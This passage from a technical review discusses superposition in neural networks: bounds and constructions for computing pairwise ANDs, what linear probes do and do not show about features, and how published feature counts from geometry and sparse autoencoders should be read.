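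In the packing argument, every feature has its own readout, with no limit on their number. Inside a network, each separate readout requires a neuron with its own row of weights. A layer of width 4,096 computes 4,096 weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can't compute a separate readout for each of the 6 × 10¹⁷ directions that fit with overlaps below 0.2.

Pairwise ANDs show how large the difference can be. The AND of two yes-or-no features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how wide a layer must be for thresholded linear readouts to get the AND of every pair of features right at once. The readout for a pair adds the two features' own readouts, so without interference its score is 0, 1 or 2, and the threshold lies between 1 and 2. With m random directions, k features active at random and the best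 common threshold, the required width is about

$$k\left(3\sqrt{2\ln k}+\sqrt{2\ln (m-k)}\right)^2$$

when k and m/k are large. For 20 active features out of a million, this is about 3,200. The best threshold is about 1.6, slightly above the midpoint, because about 20 million pairs have one active feature and only 190 have two.

By this estimate, a layer of width 4,096 contains the answers to all 500 billion ANDs. But Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored vector, not the separate readout unit they give each AND. Together, those units would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ weights.

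### Counting lists of ANDs

Adler and Shavit calculate how many bits the weights need. They consider one architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs, with the weights determining which list it computes. The order matters because later layers identify an output by its position or code. If the outputs for "French and question" and "dog and question" swap positions, the network computes a different function.

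Three features form three pairs, and there are six ways to order them. If only features 1 and 2 are active, exactly one output should be 1, and its position depends on the order. The six lists are therefore six different functions, and each needs its own setting of the weights. In general, m′ pairs have m′! orders, so for most of them the weights need at least about

$$\log_2(m'!) \approx m'\log_2\frac{m'}{e}$$

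bits, where e ≈ 2.718. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits. The argument works for any activation function and any pattern of connections, and it doesn't matter whether the inputs or outputs are in superposition.

The number of bits needed is still of order m′ log m′ if the network may make some errors. Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, each of which activates the two features of one listed pair. If the network may be wrong on 10% of these inputs, two orders that differ on more than 20% of them still need different weights. At least (0.8m′)! orders differ from one another by that much, and the logarithm of this number is of order m′ log m′. The choice of test inputs matters because, when the list covers only a small fraction of all pairs, most two-feature inputs make every listed AND 0, and a network that always outputs zeros would be right on nearly all of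 them.

To turn bits into width, suppose that the network has a constant number of layers, each with a d-by-d weight matrix, and a constant number of bits per weight. Its weights then contain of order d² bits. Since m′ log m′ cannot exceed that order, m′ can be at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\log d}.$$

At width 4,096, ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, this is 16.8 million divided by 12, or about 1.4 million outputs. The constants matter somewhat, as the exact count for a single matrix shows:

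| Bits per weight | Largest m′ with log₂(m′!) within the bits of one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 million |
| 2 | 1.7 million |
| 16 | 12 million |

The middle row uses roughly as many bits per parameter as trained language models stored in the biography experiments. More layers raise the limit because each adds d² weights.

### A construction that comes close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also design a network that computes any such list exactly, provided that at most two input features are active. Each feature has a code, which is a random set of neurons, with about log m neurons per feature. The simplest version assumes that each input feature appears in only one AND:

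1. Average the activations over each input feature's code. The result is 1 for an active feature and close to 0 for the others.
2. Choose a random set of neurons, called an output channel, for each AND, and send both of its input features there. With a bias of −1, the neurons in the channel receive 1 if both features are active, 0 if one is, and −1 if neither is. A ReLU sets the −1 to zero.
3. Average over each output channel, then give each output a new random code for the next layer to use.

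The averages in the first and third steps are lists of m and m′ numbers, far more than the network has neurons, but the network never has to compute these lists. Averaging and recoding are both linear, so the designer can multiply their matrices in advance and store only the resulting d-by-d matrix.

The drawback is that no neuron can clean up each entry of the long list separately, so small errors accumulate. The effect is easiest to see in a simpler task, which is to move m features to new codes in an arbitrary order. Each inactive feature has an average reading of order log m/d for every active feature, since that is the typical share of neurons that two codes have in common. Each neuron belongs to about m log m/d of the new codes, so the false signal it receives is of order

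$$\frac{m\log^2 m}{d^2}.$$

The width must be of order √m log m to keep this below a fixed level, so that a few steps with biases and ReLUs can remove it. A similar calculation for m′ ANDs gives a width of order √m′ log m′.

Both the body of Adler and Shavit's paper and its abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, give this width. The abstract of another version gives √(m′ log m′), which would match the lower bound exactly. For a million outputs, ignoring constants, the first expression gives a width of about 20,000 and the second about 4,500. At width 4,096, the first expression allows 65,536 outputs, while the upper limit is 1.4 million.

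The full construction is more complicated because some features appear in many ANDs. A feature in 10,000 ANDs would send a signal to 10,000 output channels whenever it was active. Adler and Shavit therefore use output channels only when both features of a pair appear in at most $m'^{1/4}$ ANDs, which is about 32 for a million outputs. Pairs with both features above this limit share codes that belong to the inputs, and pairs with only one feature above it need a third method.

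Because the outputs are exact and already in superposition, a second network of the same kind can use them directly, and errors don't build up with depth. With k active features, the required network size grows by a factor of order $k2^k \log m$. For k = 20, $k2^k$ alone is about 21 million, so the construction is not a realistic description of a layer with 20 active features.

### Memorizing the wiring

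As with memorization, the lower bound is on the number of bits in the weights, but specifying an AND takes far fewer bits than storing a table of its answers. With at most k active features, Adler and Shavit estimate that memorizing every input-output pair would take on the order of $m^k$ bits of weights, ignoring logarithms. Even for k = 2, this is far more than their construction needs, unless the list includes a large share of all pairs of features.

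The weights have to memorize which inputs lead to which output. Moving features to new codes in an arbitrary order requires only this kind of memorization, much like linking countries to their capitals. The limit on m′ log m′ has the same form as the earlier threshold for associative memories, Q ln Q = d²/2, because in both problems the weights must pick out one of many possible targets for each item.

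### One fixed list can need far fewer neurons

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list in a large family. It doesn't bound the number of neurons a particular list needs. If a network has to compute only one list, selecting it takes no bits.

If the order of the ANDs doesn't matter, the number of possible tasks is the number of ways to choose m′ pairs from all m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Adler and Shavit show that the weights still need on the order of m′ log m bits when the chosen pairs are a small enough fraction of all pairs. But if the set must include every pair, there is only one possible set, so the counting argument gives a lower bound of zero bits.

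Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study this task in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. In their network, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the m input features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of its features are active. The readout for a pair averages all the neurons connected to both features.

Suppose there are 4,096 neurons, each connected to a random 10% of the input features. A typical pair of features then shares about 41 neurons. If both features are active, all 41 respond and their average output is at least 1. If only one is active, along with some third feature, only the four or so neurons also connected to the third feature respond. The average is then about 0.1, so a threshold of ½ gives the right answer in both cases. The number of features m matters only because a larger m makes it more likely that some pair shares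 unusually few neurons or that some third feature overlaps with too many of them.

For a fixed number of active features and a permitted error ε, Hänni and colleagues prove that all pairwise ANDs of m features can be read from a layer whose width is of order 1/ε² times a power of log m. This result assumes that the network receives each input feature separately. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, each neuron has to sum approximate readouts of its features, and interference raises the width to about √m, ignoring logarithms. The abstract gives a larger figure, $m^{2/3}$. Since m features form m′ ≈ m²/2 pairs, √m is of order $m'^{1/4}$, well below the √m′ expected from the family bound.

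The two results are compatible because Hänni and colleagues fix the list in advance and choose a readout for each pair after seeing the network's weights. Those readouts identify each AND, but they are not part of the network. A network that had to output the ANDs in any requested order would need to store the information that identifies each AND in its own weights.

Shi and colleagues point out that the theorem for separate inputs includes a factor of log⁸ m, which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features if the logarithm is base 2. The guarantee is therefore of little use at realistic sizes, though the example with 41 shared neurons suggests that much smaller networks can work for typical pairs.

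Deeper networks also have to stop interference from growing from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that reduce the interference. They sketch a proof that a network of width d can then imitate almost any sparse computation with about $d^{1.5}$ features per step. They also estimate informally that a network can both store and compute with around d² features.

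| Task and source | Outputs at width d, ignoring constants | Outputs at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordered list of ANDs, upper limit (Adler and Shavit) | d²/log d | 1.4 million |
| Any ordered list of ANDs, construction (Adler and Shavit) | m′ for which √m′ log m′ = d | 66,000 |
| Each step of a deep sparse computation (Hänni and colleagues) | $d^{1.5}$ | 262,000 |
| Features stored and used, informal estimate (Hänni and colleagues) | d² | 17 million |
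| All pairwise ANDs of d² superposed features (Hänni and colleagues) | d⁴/2 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The last three rows also leave out logarithms, so their numbers are less reliable than those in the first two. Still, the last row differs from the others by a factor of millions. It counts ANDs that a suitable readout could find, but the next layer would not have the neurons or weights to use most of them separately.

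A trained language model computes one function, so the family bound doesn't apply to it directly. Adler and Shavit suggest applying the argument to the architecture before training. If training on differently shuffled versions of a text of r words always produced clearly different functions, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits. They don't prove this premise, and it cannot be true for very large texts. A trillion words would require tens of trillions of bits, while eight billion 16-bit weights contain only 128 billion, which means many shuffles would have to produce the same function.

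### Do trained networks compute this way?

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Training succeeded in an early experiment by Elhage and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, in which a small network learned to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLUs, one for each sign, but the trained network shared its neurons among features. When one feature wrongly raised another's output, a second neuron pushed that output down, and a final ReLU set any negative result to zero.

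A larger example led to a dispute. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The natural comparison is a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. When a feature's value is uniform between −1 and 1, ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

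Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the design. Braun and colleagues had placed the 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried the input past the neurons and added it to the output. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection also added a little of every feature to every other feature's output. To reduce its error, the network had to cancel these contributions as well as compute the ReLUs. The task is mathematically the same as training a plain one-layer network on the target

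$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where x is the list of feature values and the matrix M contains the unwanted mixing.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network first trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without mixing. Random matrices worked about as well as the original M, and the advantage grew with the size of their entries up to about 0.03. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions in which M had its strongest effect. These results are good evidence that the mixing term caused the network's low error. They don't fully explain the mechanism, since weights that Bhagat and colleagues constructed from M alone beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the published curves come from single training runs.

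Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a different result with a different loss. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimize the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers. Halving an error reduces its square to a quarter but its fourth power to a sixteenth, so the new loss more strongly favors spreading errors evenly. The networks of Borobia and colleagues also tolerated more active features after training on the fourth power.

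With an average of two active features, training on the squared error again produced a network that computed half the functions and ignored the other half. Training on the fourth power of the error produced one that computed all 100 about equally well. Its loss was about 1/28 of the loss from computing only 50 functions. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does this. Each feature has large positive weights to five to seven of the 50 neurons and small negative weights to the rest. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. To test whether the set of neurons identifies the feature, they moved the activations that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. The strongest output was then always the second feature's.

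A list of which neurons serve which feature, plus three numbers, is enough to build a network whose loss is only 13% higher than the trained network's. The numbers are one weight for neurons in a feature's set, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. Replacing the learned sets with designed ones that overlap as little as possible works just as well. The outputs are systematically too small, which limits how much each active feature disturbs the others.

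The sets of neurons resemble the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' all-pairs construction, although here the network computes a function of each feature separately, with two functions per neuron. The evidence from networks trained on ANDs is mixed. Shi and colleagues report that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit looked at the signs of the weights in small networks trained on lists of ANDs and found output channels. But *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained one-layer networks on all pairwise ANDs, with separate inputs and outputs, and found that the networks used extra neurons to spread each AND as widely as possible instead of assigning it to a small set.

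## What a successful linear probe shows about features

Researchers often conclude that a layer represents a feature because a linear readout separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. This assumes that the readout would also work on other inputs and that the network itself makes some use of what the readout finds. In a bolder version of the argument, researchers count the labelings that a linear readout can separate and conclude from a large count that the layer represents a great many things. The best-known use of such a count comes from neuroscience.

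### Counting classifications in monkey prefrontal cortex

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and co-authors analyzed recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in succession and had to remember the objects and their order. After a delay, it either judged whether a new sequence matched the old one or picked the two objects in the right order from a set of three. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so with two kinds of test there were 24 conditions.

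Many neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of these aspects. One neuron responded when a particular object came first, and responded more strongly if the monkey expected the matching test.

There are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, ways to label 24 conditions as positive or negative. Rigotti and co-authors estimated how many of these labelings a linear classifier could implement. The classifier had to give the same output on every trial of a condition, and they tested it on trials it had not seen. They defined the dimensionality of the activity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of labelings the classifier could implement. The dimensionality rose to the maximum of 24 as they added neurons. To go beyond 237 neurons, they made artificial ones by swapping the objects' identities in real recordings. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single aspect of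 the condition gave fewer than eight dimensions, because such neurons can vary along only three directions for the first object, three for the second and one for the test.

Below the maximum, the base-2 logarithm of the number of separable labelings is a rough guide to the number of dimensions. By Cover's formula, 24 noise-free points in general position in 12 dimensions have $2^{23}$ separable labelings, so the logarithm would give a dimensionality of 23.

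The monkeys made enough mistakes to compare correct and error trials only when they had to pick out the objects, which leaves 12 conditions. The dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials, yet a decoder could identify both objects equally accurately on both. The drop came from the part of the neurons' responses that was not a sum of separate contributions from each aspect. Without this part, the dimensionality no longer differed between correct and error trials.

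The study supports a claim about flexibility, that when all 24 activity patterns are linearly independent, a neuron that receives them can learn any yes-or-no response to the 24 conditions by changing only its own weights. But ten yes-or-no features describe every condition: four possible first objects, four possible second objects and two tests. The 16.8 million labelings are ways of combining these features. On error trials, the number of separable labelings fell while the object features remained just as readable, so one can change without the other in real data as well as in theory.

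*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar drop in mice, which had to combine two cues to find the rewarded direction. In the retrosplenial cortex, the information per cell about the XOR of the cues was 86% lower when the mouse chose wrongly. This task requires the XOR, so there is more reason to think that the brain uses it. Still, this comparison, like the one in monkeys, is a correlation between activity and behavior.

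### Readouts that generalize to new conditions

If a layer has a feature for "is in French", the same readout should work whether or not the text mentions a dog. A separable labeling need not pass this test. Suppose that f is +1 for French text and −1 for other text, that g is +1 if the text mentions a dog and −1 otherwise, and that the activations are

$$(f,\; g,\; 0.2\,fg).$$

The third activation is a faint trace of the combination. It makes "exactly one of the two" separable, along with every other labeling of the four cases. Now train two probes using only texts that mention a dog, with the difference between the positive and the negative activations as each probe's weights:

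| Probe | Weights | Score for French, no dog | Score for not French, no dog | Result on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In French | (2, 0, 0.4) | 1.92 | −1.92 | Both right |
| Exactly one of the two | (−2, 0, −0.4) | −1.92 | 1.92 | Both wrong |

Among texts that mention a dog, "exactly one of the two" just means "not French", and the probe learns that simpler property.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, built their analysis on this distinction. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once without warning, so every trial belonged to one of two contexts. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in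 35 ways. Three of these divisions correspond to the context, the expected reward and the correct action.

For each division, Bernardi and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. In ordinary decoding, they trained a linear classifier on some trials from every condition and tested it on other trials from the same conditions. To measure what they call cross-condition generalization, they left entire conditions out of the training data and tested the classifier on those. For example, they trained a classifier to recognize the context using only rewarded conditions, then tested it on unrewarded ones.

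The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Just after an image appeared, ordinary decoding worked for nearly all 35 divisions, with an average accuracy of 0.88 to 0.89 in each area. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, ordinary decoding had an accuracy of about 0.9 for the context, but cross-condition generalization was at chance. The expected reward and the correct action generalized across conditions in all three areas.

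A small artificial network provides a check because its relevant properties are known. Bernardi and colleagues trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. A linear classifier could decode all 35 divisions of the eight digits into two groups of four from the network's last hidden layer, which had 100 units. Only the two divisions that the network had learned to report generalized to left-out digits significantly better than chance. Counting separable labelings would not have distinguished these two from the other 33.

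The evidence that behavior depends on this kind of generalization is weaker. On error trials, cross-condition generalization for the context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the two prefrontal areas. All three drops were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding showed no significant drop, but its average fell by similar amounts (0.069, 0.063 and 0.053). The two results differ mainly in their uncertainty, which was about three times as large for ordinary decoding.

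### Separation by chance

When a linear probe of a language model is trained on fewer than about 2d inputs, where d is the dimension of the layer, it can usually fit even randomly assigned labels. Perfect training accuracy is then no evidence that the layer encodes the property being probed.

Ordinary probing datasets can fall well within this range. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post, Sam Marks probed LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model with a width of 5,120. He trained one probe on 2,400 statements about cities, far below the threshold of 10,240. He reported accuracies on another 600 statements.

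Limiting a probe to a few neurons chosen in advance makes it harder to separate labels by chance. A readout of ten such neurons can typically separate coin-toss labels for only about 20 inputs. But researchers often pick the neurons that work best, and this selection makes chance separation much easier.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single neuron. Suppose its activations are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, and a readout uses only their sign. For P inputs, the chance that either the signs or their opposites match a coin-toss labeling is $2^{1-P}$, which is one half for two inputs. With 4,096 independent neurons to choose from, the expected number that match is

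$$4096 \times 2^{1-P} = 2^{13-P}.$$

At 10 inputs, about eight neurons match perfectly by chance. At 13 inputs, the chance that at least one does is 63%. There are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten neurons out of 4,096, and the expected number of choices that separate the inputs by chance stays above one until about 145 inputs. This is a rough upper limit on chance separation, because overlapping choices tend to succeed or fail together.

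Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, study the same effect for large d when the readout uses a fixed fraction ρ of the neurons. They calculate that the best choice of neurons can separate more randomly labeled inputs than the usual 2ρd. Their statistical-physics method is not rigorous, and they describe their capacity figures as approximate. In 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, they also used a simple search to find neurons that separated more than 2ρd inputs, though fewer than the predicted capacity, so chance separation beyond the usual threshold doesn't require an exhaustive search.

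The same caution applies when researchers try many layers or word positions and report the best probe. In all these cases, they must make the selection without using the final test inputs.

### What held-out inputs and controls rule out

Testing a probe on held-out inputs can rule out the possibility that it separated the training inputs only by chance. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, any probe's expected accuracy on new inputs is 50%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy of 60% would be about six standard deviations above chance.

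This reasoning assumes that the held-out inputs are independent of the training inputs, which a random split of a small dataset does not guarantee. Some of Marks's probes scored below 50% on held-out statements, and he traced this to the split. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and eight end up in the training set, five true and three false. The two held-out statements are both false, so a probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true and get both wrong. A commenter on the post suggested drawing the training and test sets separately, with replacement, to remove this effect, though the two sets would overlap slightly.

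A probe can also reach high held-out accuracy by memorizing a label for each word. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a control for this, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe that memorizes these labels can do well on new sentences, although the labels have no linguistic meaning. Hewitt and Liang compared a probe's accuracy on a real task, such as identifying parts of speech, with its accuracy on the random labels. A large gap shows that memorizing one label per word does not explain the probe's success on the real task, but the probe may still have picked up a property that merely correlates with the intended one.

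Training the same probe on an untrained network shows whether the probe's success depends on the network's training. Random weights don't erase the input, so a probe may still find the word "banana" in the activations of a network that has learned nothing. Marks used this kind of baseline, shuffling the weights within each parameter matrix of LLaMA-2-13B and training the same probes on the shuffled network's activations. Mixed selectivity doesn't require training either. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of neurons showed it in simulations of a reservoir network, whose internal connections are random and fixed.

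If a probe works equally well on the untrained network, training did not make the property readable, but the trained network may still use the property. Chou and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which networks learned to perform well while their weights hardly changed. In that case, the final readout learns to use properties that were readable before training.

### ANDs in a layer with random weights

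Hänni and colleagues also prove that a single layer of ReLU neurons with random weights and no biases makes the AND of every pair of its input features linearly readable. The required width grows only as a power of log m, as it does for their designed network for separate, sparse inputs, even though nobody chooses the random layer's weights to compute ANDs.

A readout for the AND of features 1 and 2 can compare neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign with neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If both features are active, their contributions add in the first group and partly cancel in the second. With weights drawn from a standard normal distribution and no other features active, the average output is about 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. If only feature 1 is active, the weight for feature 2 doesn't affect any neuron's output, so the two groups have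 the same expected average. Subtracting the second group's average from the first's therefore gives about 0.47 when both features are active and about 0 otherwise.

With 4,096 random neurons and 1,000 input features, at most two of which are active at once, the readout has a standard deviation of about 0.026. A threshold halfway between 0 and 0.47 is therefore nine standard deviations from either value. There are 499,500 possible ANDs of two features and about as many possible inputs. By a bell-curve estimate, the expected number of errors across all 250 billion AND-input pairs is far below one.

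This example passes most of the tests above. Each readout works on held-out inputs and still works when a different third feature accompanies one member of the pair. But the network has no later layers, so nothing in it uses the ANDs. Of the controls discussed so far, only the untrained baseline would indicate a problem.

The effect weakens quickly as more features become active. With 20 active features, the gap between the groups falls to about 0.12 and the standard deviation rises to 0.08, so this readout would often fail at width 4,096. It would need about 300,000 neurons to put the threshold six standard deviations away, though a better readout might need fewer. The theorem covers only yes-or-no features and doesn't imply that every AND is readable in a real language model.

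If two features and their AND are readable, so is their XOR, because

$$f_1 \text{ XOR } f_2 = f_1 + f_2 - 2\,(f_1 \text{ AND } f_2).$$

Marks found such XORs in language models, including some that seemed to him to serve no purpose. He argued that if a model represented every XOR of its features, including XORs of three or more, the total would grow as $2^m$. A commenter on his post replied that many of these XORs may be side effects. If a model computes "in French" slightly differently when the text mentions a dog, that difference is enough for a probe to find the XOR. Another commenter thought some of the XORs could be useful, such as those that combine a property with the presence of the word "not".

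The strength of the evidence is also in question. In one commenter's tentative replication on another model, probes reached over 90% accuracy for each of two features but at most 75% for their XOR. A probe that finds only the OR of the two features would also reach 75% if all four combinations were equally common, because OR and XOR differ only when both features are present.

Readable XORs can also affect how well ordinary probes generalize. In the example with activations (f, g, 0.2fg), the probe for French still worked on texts without a dog because the coefficient of fg was only 0.2. If the third activation were fg at full strength, the probe's weights would be (2, 0, 2), and its score on every text without a dog would be zero. Marks noted that probes usually generalize better than this, which suggests that XORs, where they are readable, affect the activations less than the features do.

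### Whether the model uses the property

Before a later layer can compute with a feature, the feature has to be more than separable. Hänni and colleagues distinguish separability from the stricter condition used earlier for linear recovery, that a readout stays close to the feature's value on every input. If two features meet the stricter condition, a few ReLU neurons can make their AND and OR readable. Separability alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the first of two activations is positive for French text and the second is positive for text that mentions a dog:

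| Input | Activations |
|---|---|
| French, dog | (0.01, 5) and (5, 0.01) |
| French, no dog | (10, −0.01) |
| Not French, dog | (−0.01, 10) |
| Neither | (−0.01, −0.01) |

Linear probes for "French" and "dog" each classify all five inputs correctly. But no linear probe can separate the two inputs that have both features from the other three, because the point halfway between those two lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Hänni and colleagues show that when margins are small enough, even adding a layer of neurons may not make the AND of two features separable.

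A model may not use a feature even if the feature meets the stricter condition. *Compressed Computation* calls the readout layer in its AND experiments a stand-in for a trained probe or for later layers that need a large share of the pairs. Only the later layers would be part of the model, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers usually intervene. They remove or add the feature's contribution to the activations and check whether the model's output changes accordingly, for instance whether it stops answering in French. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a six-level scale, with a successful probe near the bottom. For claims near the top, they require an intervention with a measured change in behavior. In the random layer, changing the score of an AND would not affect behavior, because nothing in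 the model uses it.

Interventions also have limits, some of which follow from the geometry of superposition. For example, the probe's weights may be the wrong direction to add to the activations. In the earlier construction with feature directions $c_i + 3a$ and readout weights $c_i + 3b$, adding feature i's direction to the activations raises its readout by about 1 and leaves the others nearly unchanged. Adding its readout weights instead raises its own readout by about 10 and every other readout by about 9, so any change in behavior could come from almost any feature in the layer.

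Pushing activations along the correct direction also has side effects. If feature directions are random and the width is 4,096, adding a feature at its normal strength shifts a typical other readout by only 1/64. Amplifying the feature 32-fold shifts it by ½, enough to cross the threshold used in the earlier examples. Activations that far from normal may also change the output in ways that are poor evidence of how the model handles real text.

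A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, or may use the property only for outputs that the researcher didn't measure.

Probes and interventions of this kind both start from a property that someone has already named, so even if every test succeeded, they would give a list of confirmed features with no estimate of how many remain. Most published feature counts come from methods that learn a dictionary of directions from the activations without labels.

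## What published feature counts measure

Published figures for how many features a language model has, or has room for, run from a few thousand to several quadrillion. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted and from settings they chose before counting.

### Estimates from geometry

Guha estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions are available in dozens of open-weight models. To set the permitted overlap for each model, Guha measures the cosine similarity of every pair of token embeddings and takes the mean plus two standard deviations. This limit is meant to separate accidental similarity from the higher similarity of related tokens, like "cat" and "cats".

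A fitted formula then turns overlap and width into a count. Guha had an optimizer push between 2,000 and 32,000 vectors as far apart as it could, in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions, and recorded the largest overlap that remained. The simplest curve that fits the results is

$$m = d\,e^{d\mu^2/1.29}.$$

The published counts use a version with four fitted constants:

| Model | Width d | Permitted overlap μ | Directions |
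|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 6.4 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.060 | 15 million |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 4,096 | 0.070 | 133 million |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million |
| Llama-2-70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

The last two models have the same width, but their counts differ by a factor of almost 200 million because the embeddings of Llama-2-70B overlap more. Guha therefore considers the absolute values unreliable and recommends using the counts only to compare models. Guha gives no count for models with an overlap above 0.2, such as GPT-OSS-20B.

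The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. Both curves fit the optimizer's results well, but for Llama-2-7B the simple formula gives about 2.2 billion directions, over 50 times the published 40 million. Either figure is a long extrapolation, because the optimizer's results stop at 32,000 vectors.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes no pair exceeds the overlap limit, but the rule sets that limit at the mean plus two standard deviations, which some pairs of embeddings always exceed. For a billion random directions at width 4,096, the overlaps average zero with a standard deviation of 1/64, so the rule sets the limit at 1/32. The formula then gives a maximum of only about 90,000 directions, which can't be an upper bound because the set already contains a billion.

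The same mismatch undermines Guha's argument that training packs embeddings far more tightly than chance. Guha finds that only about 277 random directions fit within the overlap of 0.065 measured for Llama-2-7B's 32,000 token embeddings. But by the rule Guha applied to the embeddings, 32,000 random directions would have an overlap of about 0.031, less than half the model's.

The estimate does not include k, the number of features active together. Neither does a calculation of how much a given number of directions must overlap. Among 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical direction has an overlap of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor. Among ten trillion in 8,192 dimensions, the overlap is only about 0.08. The smaller set is more crowded, but whether an overlap of 0.15 does any harm depends on k. With five features active at random and a threshold of ½, the interference estimate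 used earlier gives a false positive on about one input in 200,000 at width 768. With 20 active, it gives about 16 false positives per input at that width, but still almost none for the ten trillion features at width 8,192.

### Dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders

Guha cites the millions of features that Anthropic extracted from one of its models as direct evidence of superposition. Those features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a layer's recorded activations. It first applies a large number of linear readouts to the activation vector, each with a bias and a ReLU. The resulting numbers are the values of its units, which many researchers call latents. It then multiplies each latent's value $z_i$ by a learned direction $u_i$ and adds up the products, plus a constant vector, to get a reconstruction ĥ of the activations h. Training minimizes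 the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert u_i \rVert .$$

The second term penalizes activity in the latents, so most of them are zero on any one input. The reconstruction is then a sparse sum of directions, as activations are in the standard picture of superposition, so researchers often treat the latents as estimates of the model's features.

Anthropic first published *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024. The team trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time:

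| Latents in the dictionary | Share inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens | Latents active at least once | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Anthropic did not publish the model's width, so outsiders can't calculate the number of latents per dimension. The number of active latents also depends on the sample. A latent that responds to one token in a billion has a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, so it would almost certainly be counted as inactive.

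The team had no estimate of the total number of features but thought the dictionaries were quite likely orders of magnitude short. They expected that finding all the features with this method would take much more computation than training the model had. One reason was that Claude could name every London borough, while the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. But the team pointed out that a model can identify something by combining features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The model may therefore have no separate feature for a borough that lacks a latent.

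There is decent evidence that the latents are more than relabeled neurons. For 82% of a random sample from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Another Claude model could also explain and predict the activity of 100 random latents better than that of 100 random neurons. The latents' names still call for some caution. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes one latent as responding to the Golden Gate Bridge, based on the examples that activate it most strongly, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when this latent is active.

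### Why dictionary size is a poor feature count

Researchers choose the number of latents before training, usually based on how much compute they have. Anthropic found that the dictionary size with the lowest training loss grows roughly as a power of the compute budget. The count of 34 million latents therefore depends at least as much on the compute budget as on Claude.

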